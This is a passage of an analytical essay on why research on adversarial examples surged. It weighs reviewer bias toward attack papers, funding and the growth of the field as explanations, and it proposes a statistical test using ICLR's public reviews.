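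- **Stop signs.** Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway.
- **Malware.** The author of a malicious program can rewrite all of it, and has no reason to start from a randomly chosen file and change only a little.
- **Face recognition.** Printed eyeglass frames may fool the software at a checkpoint, but a good disguise would also fool the guard.

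Real attackers often make changes that anyone can see. People who illegally stream a boxing match, for instance, may crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers don't mind.

The shared score was also unreliable. Finding the most damaging change within the budget is generally too hard to do exactly, so every score depends on how well the researchers searched for it. Other researchers had already shown that 18 defenses were weaker than reported, and Gilmer and colleagues found it "disquieting" that the literature still relied so heavily on this one measure.

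In *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, Evans (2018) asked whether the topic was fooling academic conferences. He compared the conferences to a classifier that labels the work "awesome", although its value to society was unclear. Of the 16 papers available online from the workshop where he was speaking, he found that nine used a definition of adversarial examples, and six of those nine used the one that requires a small change. Evans argued that a definition leads to attacks, and that each attack leads to defenses that stop only one version of it.

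This crowding fits the idea that easy experiments attracted researchers, but shared rules also make results comparable, which is a good scientific reason to adopt them. Easily available data can't explain the timing, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 are older than the surge. Shared attack code is a better explanation, since the CleverHans library appeared in October 2016.

Rando and colleagues complain that researchers have no agreed way to score attacks on language models, yet language models are now the most common target on Waseda University's list. The research can evidently grow without an agreed score. It may be enough that the work is easy to start, since anyone can type a prompt into a chatbot.

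Musser and colleagues say that the incentives of academics, companies and government researchers all encourage, to some extent, a fixation on small gains in performance metrics. This could explain why the field has produced so many minor variants of known methods. It could also discourage defensive work outside the field, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Their claim about incentives reflects the views of workshop participants, who didn't measure those incentives.

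### Are attacks easier to publish?

An attack paper has to show that a model can fail, while a defense paper has to show that a model won't fail under any permitted attack. Zhang considers this difference one of the main reasons for the surplus of attack papers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten independent ideas for an attack each have a 10% chance of breaking a new defense. At least one of them works with a probability of

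1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

A researcher who tries all ten ideas will probably have an attack to publish, while the defense has only a 35% chance of surviving.

Zhang describes several other advantages of attack research:

- **Novelty.** Every new model or product gives attackers something new to break. After the GPT models appeared, for example, researchers published a surge of papers on membership inference against language models, many of them with weak evaluations.
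- **Test conditions.** Some attacks reconstruct private training data from the updates that devices send in federated learning. They often work best when an update comes from a single training example. A defense has to work under more varied and realistic conditions.
- **Side effects.** A defense that makes a model more robust may weaken its privacy, so its developers have more to check.
- **Cost.** A laboratory can extract a neural network from a chip by measuring the chip's physical signals with ordinary equipment. Preventing this may require redesigning the chip.

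Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, also think reviewers are stricter with defenses. So many defenses have failed that reviewers now suspect inadequate testing even without evidence of a flaw, and the review period is too short for authors to run more tests. Researchers therefore have little reason to work on defenses.

Eykholt and colleagues discuss a paper from USENIX Security 2023 as an example of leniency towards attacks. In its scenario, a hospital employee reads a patient's file and hides this from a program that looks for suspicious access. The employee is assumed to have full access to the program and to know at least part of the hospital's access records. An average week has 82,498 records, and 30% of them would be about 24,700, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. An employee would probably need help from the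 hospital's technical staff to get the required knowledge, and those staff could bypass the program altogether.

Eykholt and colleagues say that this paper is typical, but one example can't show that reviewers generally favor attacks. Reviewers also accept weak defenses, including the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020.

Attack papers are in the majority at security and vision conferences, but defense papers outnumber them at the leading machine learning conferences. That would be surprising if attacks had these advantages everywhere. Zhang attributes the difference to the norms of each research community. This is plausible, but it would mean that the logic of attack and defense, which is the same at every conference, is only part of the explanation. Researchers may also choose venues that suit their work, for instance by sending papers with mathematical guarantees to machine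 learning conferences.

### Two objections to Zhang's argument

Zhang considers the objection that a surplus of attack papers may be what the field needs. Researchers can't defend a system before they know how it fails, and defenses designed too early may be weak or misleading. Attack research can also show that a threat is smaller than people believed, as one survey showed for the reconstruction of training data in federated learning.

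Zhang accepts this for new subjects but not for adversarial examples, membership inference or model theft, which researchers have studied for years. In these areas, one more attack may be worth less than a better defense. This argument doesn't depend on the widening gap between attack and defense papers, which Zhang also cites.

The other objection is that the world needs better use of existing defenses rather than more papers about them. A defense may be too slow or expensive, or may require hardware changes. Much of the work on these problems happens inside companies, which have reason to keep their protections secret, while an outsider who breaks a company's model has good reason to publish. In a survey of model theft that Zhang cites, the researchers were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of attack, but unpublished ones could exist.

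If so, the surplus of attack work looks larger in the literature than it is. Some defensive work may also go unpublished because it is too routine for a paper. A participant in the workshop behind Musser and colleagues' report said that adding a machine learning model to a product takes two lines of code, while adding defenses can take hundreds. Zhang replies that secret defenses don't help other researchers learn what works, so public research on defenses still needs better rewards, though the paper doesn't specify them.

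### Growth of machine learning as a whole

If research on adversarial examples had simply grown along with machine learning, its share of the field would have stayed constant. Over the whole period, the share was close to constant. The number of new papers has risen five- to eightfold since 2019, which is only 1.1 to 1.8 times the growth of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS up to 2025.

Even the steep rise before 2019 may have been less unusual than it looks. The yearly number of papers on adversarial examples grew almost fivefold between 2016–17 and August 2019. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2021) report in *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* that submissions to ICLR rose 5.2-fold, from 489 for the 2017 conference to 2,558 for 2020. Authors submit the autumn before each conference, so the two periods nearly match. But ICLR was a young conference and probably grew faster than machine learning in general.

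The share changed within the period. In *Learning representations of learning representations*, González-Márquez and Kobak (2024) sorted ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024 by their author-supplied keywords. The adversarial group, with 870 papers, was the second largest after reinforcement learning. This count is approximate because "adversarial training" can also mean a way of training image generators. On a map that placed similar abstracts close together, adversarial examples were among the topics that had lost popularity by 2024.

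General growth explains much of the increase in the number of papers, but it can't explain why this topic became so large.

### Funding and academic evaluation

Output rose steeply in India and China and fell slightly in the United States. We would expect such differences if government funding and university rules for pay and promotion caused the surge, because governments fund different subjects and universities have different rules. But the same differences would appear if some countries had trained more AI researchers, or if their researchers had started publishing more in English.

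The American decline shows that more money for AI doesn't automatically produce more papers on adversarial examples. Musser and colleagues note that the federal government had recently put significant funding into AI research, partly through laws passed in 2020 and 2022. Much of the official rhetoric concerned "basic" research and public datasets. Musser and colleagues recommended that public programs give security more weight, because companies may invest too little in it. The decline doesn't show that funding has no effect, since grants take years to lead to papers and output might otherwise have fallen further.

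A program devoted to the subject would provide a clearer test of whether funding changes what researchers study. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has funded work on defenses through one called GARD. If the money had this effect, defenses should make up a larger share of the recipients' papers after the funding than before. Counting only the papers that acknowledge GARD wouldn't be enough, because DARPA may have chosen people who already worked on defenses.

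The effect of publication rewards is also uncertain. A university that pays for each paper, or promotes people by the number they publish, encourages quick projects. India's output grew fastest, but few of its articles are highly cited. Such rewards could explain this pattern, but so could rapid growth at universities with little money and few foreign partners. Separating these causes would require comparing output before and after a change in the reward rules, and checking whether other AI topics changed in the same way.

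### An unsolved problem

Researchers may also have chosen the subject to learn why models and people see differently. The broken defenses counted in *AutoAdvExBench* show that the problem remains open.

González-Márquez and Kobak searched the titles of ICLR papers for "understanding", "rethinking" or a question mark, which they took as signs of a controversial topic. Such titles were unusually common in papers on adversarial examples, language models and a few other subjects. This is some evidence that many researchers working on adversarial examples were trying to explain something and not just to improve a score.

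If an unsolved problem attracts researchers for its own sake, adversarial examples shouldn't have lost popularity at ICLR. But researchers may have left because they no longer expected a solution, or because questions about language models seemed more urgent. Paper counts can hardly refute the idea that unsolved problems attract researchers, since both growth and decline fit it.

Researchers can work seriously on a problem they have posed badly. Evans compared the field to alchemy, which had a clear and testable goal, an established theory and careful laboratory methods. The theory was wrong and nobody turned lead into gold, but the work led to modern chemistry.

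### Why published papers can't isolate incentives

The number of papers at a conference depends on how many authors submit and on how many of their papers reviewers accept. The ratio of published attack papers to published defense papers is therefore

(attacks submitted ÷ defenses submitted) × (acceptance rate of attacks ÷ acceptance rate of defenses).

A published count gives only the product of the two. In Zhang's data, for instance, NeurIPS has 0.82 attack papers for each defense paper. The table shows three invented conferences with the same ratio.

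| Reviewers | Attacks submitted | Attacks accepted | Defenses submitted | Defenses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat both alike | 328 | 82 (25%) | 400 | 100 (25%) |
| Favor attacks | 205 | 82 (40%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |
| Favor defenses | 410 | 82 (20%) | 250 | 100 (40%) |

At the second conference, an attack paper is twice as likely to be accepted as a defense paper, but accepted defense papers still outnumber accepted attack papers. Reviewers at machine learning conferences could therefore prefer attacks even though most of the papers there are defenses, and a surplus of attack papers at security conferences doesn't prove that reviewers there prefer them.

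ArXiv counts include many rejected papers, but not all of them. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) searched Semantic Scholar, a database that covers arXiv, for 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 and found 77% of them. Most of the 8,270 missing papers were rejected submissions that never appeared on arXiv. If ICLR accepted about 30% of submissions and nearly all the missing papers were rejected, the search failed to find roughly a third of the rejected papers. Some of those may be in the database under a new title.

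### A test with ICLR's public reviews

ICLR makes its rejected submissions public, along with the reviews and decisions. Someone could therefore compare the acceptance rates of attack and defense papers directly, in four steps:

1. Collect all submissions on adversarial examples.
2. Label each as attack, defense or other by its main contribution, without looking at the decision.
3. Compare acceptance rates within each year, since the overall rate changes. It fell from 32.5% in 2019 to 26.5% in 2020, according to Wang and colleagues.
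4. Allow for other differences between the two groups, such as the authors' institutions.

The attack and defense labels would have to come from the abstracts, because the authors' keywords are misleading. In González-Márquez and Kobak's data, "adversarial attack" and its plural appear 227 times and "adversarial defense" only 50 times, but many defense papers probably use "adversarial training" (217) or "adversarial robustness" (241) instead.

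*An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) found that at ICLR 2020, papers from the ten highest-ranked universities had an advantage in acceptance decisions equivalent to an extra 0.15 points in the average review score. If those universities submitted more attack papers, attack papers would be more likely to be accepted for a reason unrelated to their content.

Matching similar papers is one way to deal with this. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022) selected 1,051 ICLR papers and looked for a similar one for each among 4,262 others. Papers on robustness and adversarial examples made up 15.6% of the selected group and 12.9% of the others before matching, and 15.6% of both afterwards. The study also matched papers on their reviewers' ratings. A comparison of attacks and defenses shouldn't do that, because if reviewers are stricter with defenses,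 they would give them lower ratings, and matching on those ratings would hide the effect being tested.

Comparing average ratings instead of decisions would be reasonable if both groups came from the same research area. Comparing ratings across areas is riskier, as the title of *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) indicates.

There are enough papers to find a large difference but not a small one. The 870 papers in the adversarial group come from the 53% of submissions that González-Márquez and Kobak could label. If the rest contain the same share, there were about 1,600 by 2024. Suppose that 600 are attacks and 600 are defenses, with acceptance rates near 28%. The standard error of the difference between the two rates would be

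√(2 × 0.28 × 0.72 / 600) ≈ 2.6 percentage points.

Such studies would then detect a true difference of about seven points roughly four times out of five, but would usually miss a difference of two or three points.

Chance also plays a large part in whether a paper is accepted. In simulations by Tran and colleagues, new reviewers would have accepted only 66% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2020.

### What ICLR data show so far

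No one appears to have published this comparison. The closest result comes from Wang and colleagues, who used software to group the 2,558 submissions to ICLR 2020 into 99 clusters by wording. The cluster on black-box attacks had the highest acceptance rate, 53.33%, twice the conference's average.

The cluster may have been too small for its 53.33% acceptance rate to be strong evidence that reviewers like attacks. That rate could mean as few as eight accepted papers out of 15. If every paper had a 26.5% chance of acceptance, a group of 15 would do at least that well 2.5% of the time, but at least one of 99 separate groups of that size would do so about nine times out of ten. If the cluster instead had 16 accepted papers out of 30, the chance that at least one of 99 such groups would do as well falls to about one in seven. These probabilities are rough because the real clusters overlap and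 vary in size.

Adversarial machine learning as a whole had an acceptance rate only slightly above average. Wang and colleagues ranked the clusters by acceptance rate, and this one came 31st, so its rate must lie between those of reinforcement learning (20th, 31.58%) and work on the language model BERT (38th, 27.27%). Since the cluster includes the black-box attacks, its other papers had a lower rate, but they covered other kinds of attack as well as defenses.

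González-Márquez and Kobak found no systematic differences in acceptance between topics at ICLR from 2017 to 2024. They judged this by looking at their map, on which a modest difference between neighboring groups would be hard to see. Tran and colleagues broke down the results of ICLR 2020 by topic, with a single category for adversarial machine learning. Reviewers could favor attacks over defenses within such a category without changing its overall acceptance rate.

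Even the full test would miss one effect of incentives. If researchers expect reviewers to be hard on defenses, they may submit only their best defense papers or stop working on defenses. Reviewers could then accept defense and attack papers at the same rate, even though the higher standard had kept many defense papers from being written or submitted. A higher acceptance rate for attacks would be more informative, but it could also mean that the attack papers were better.
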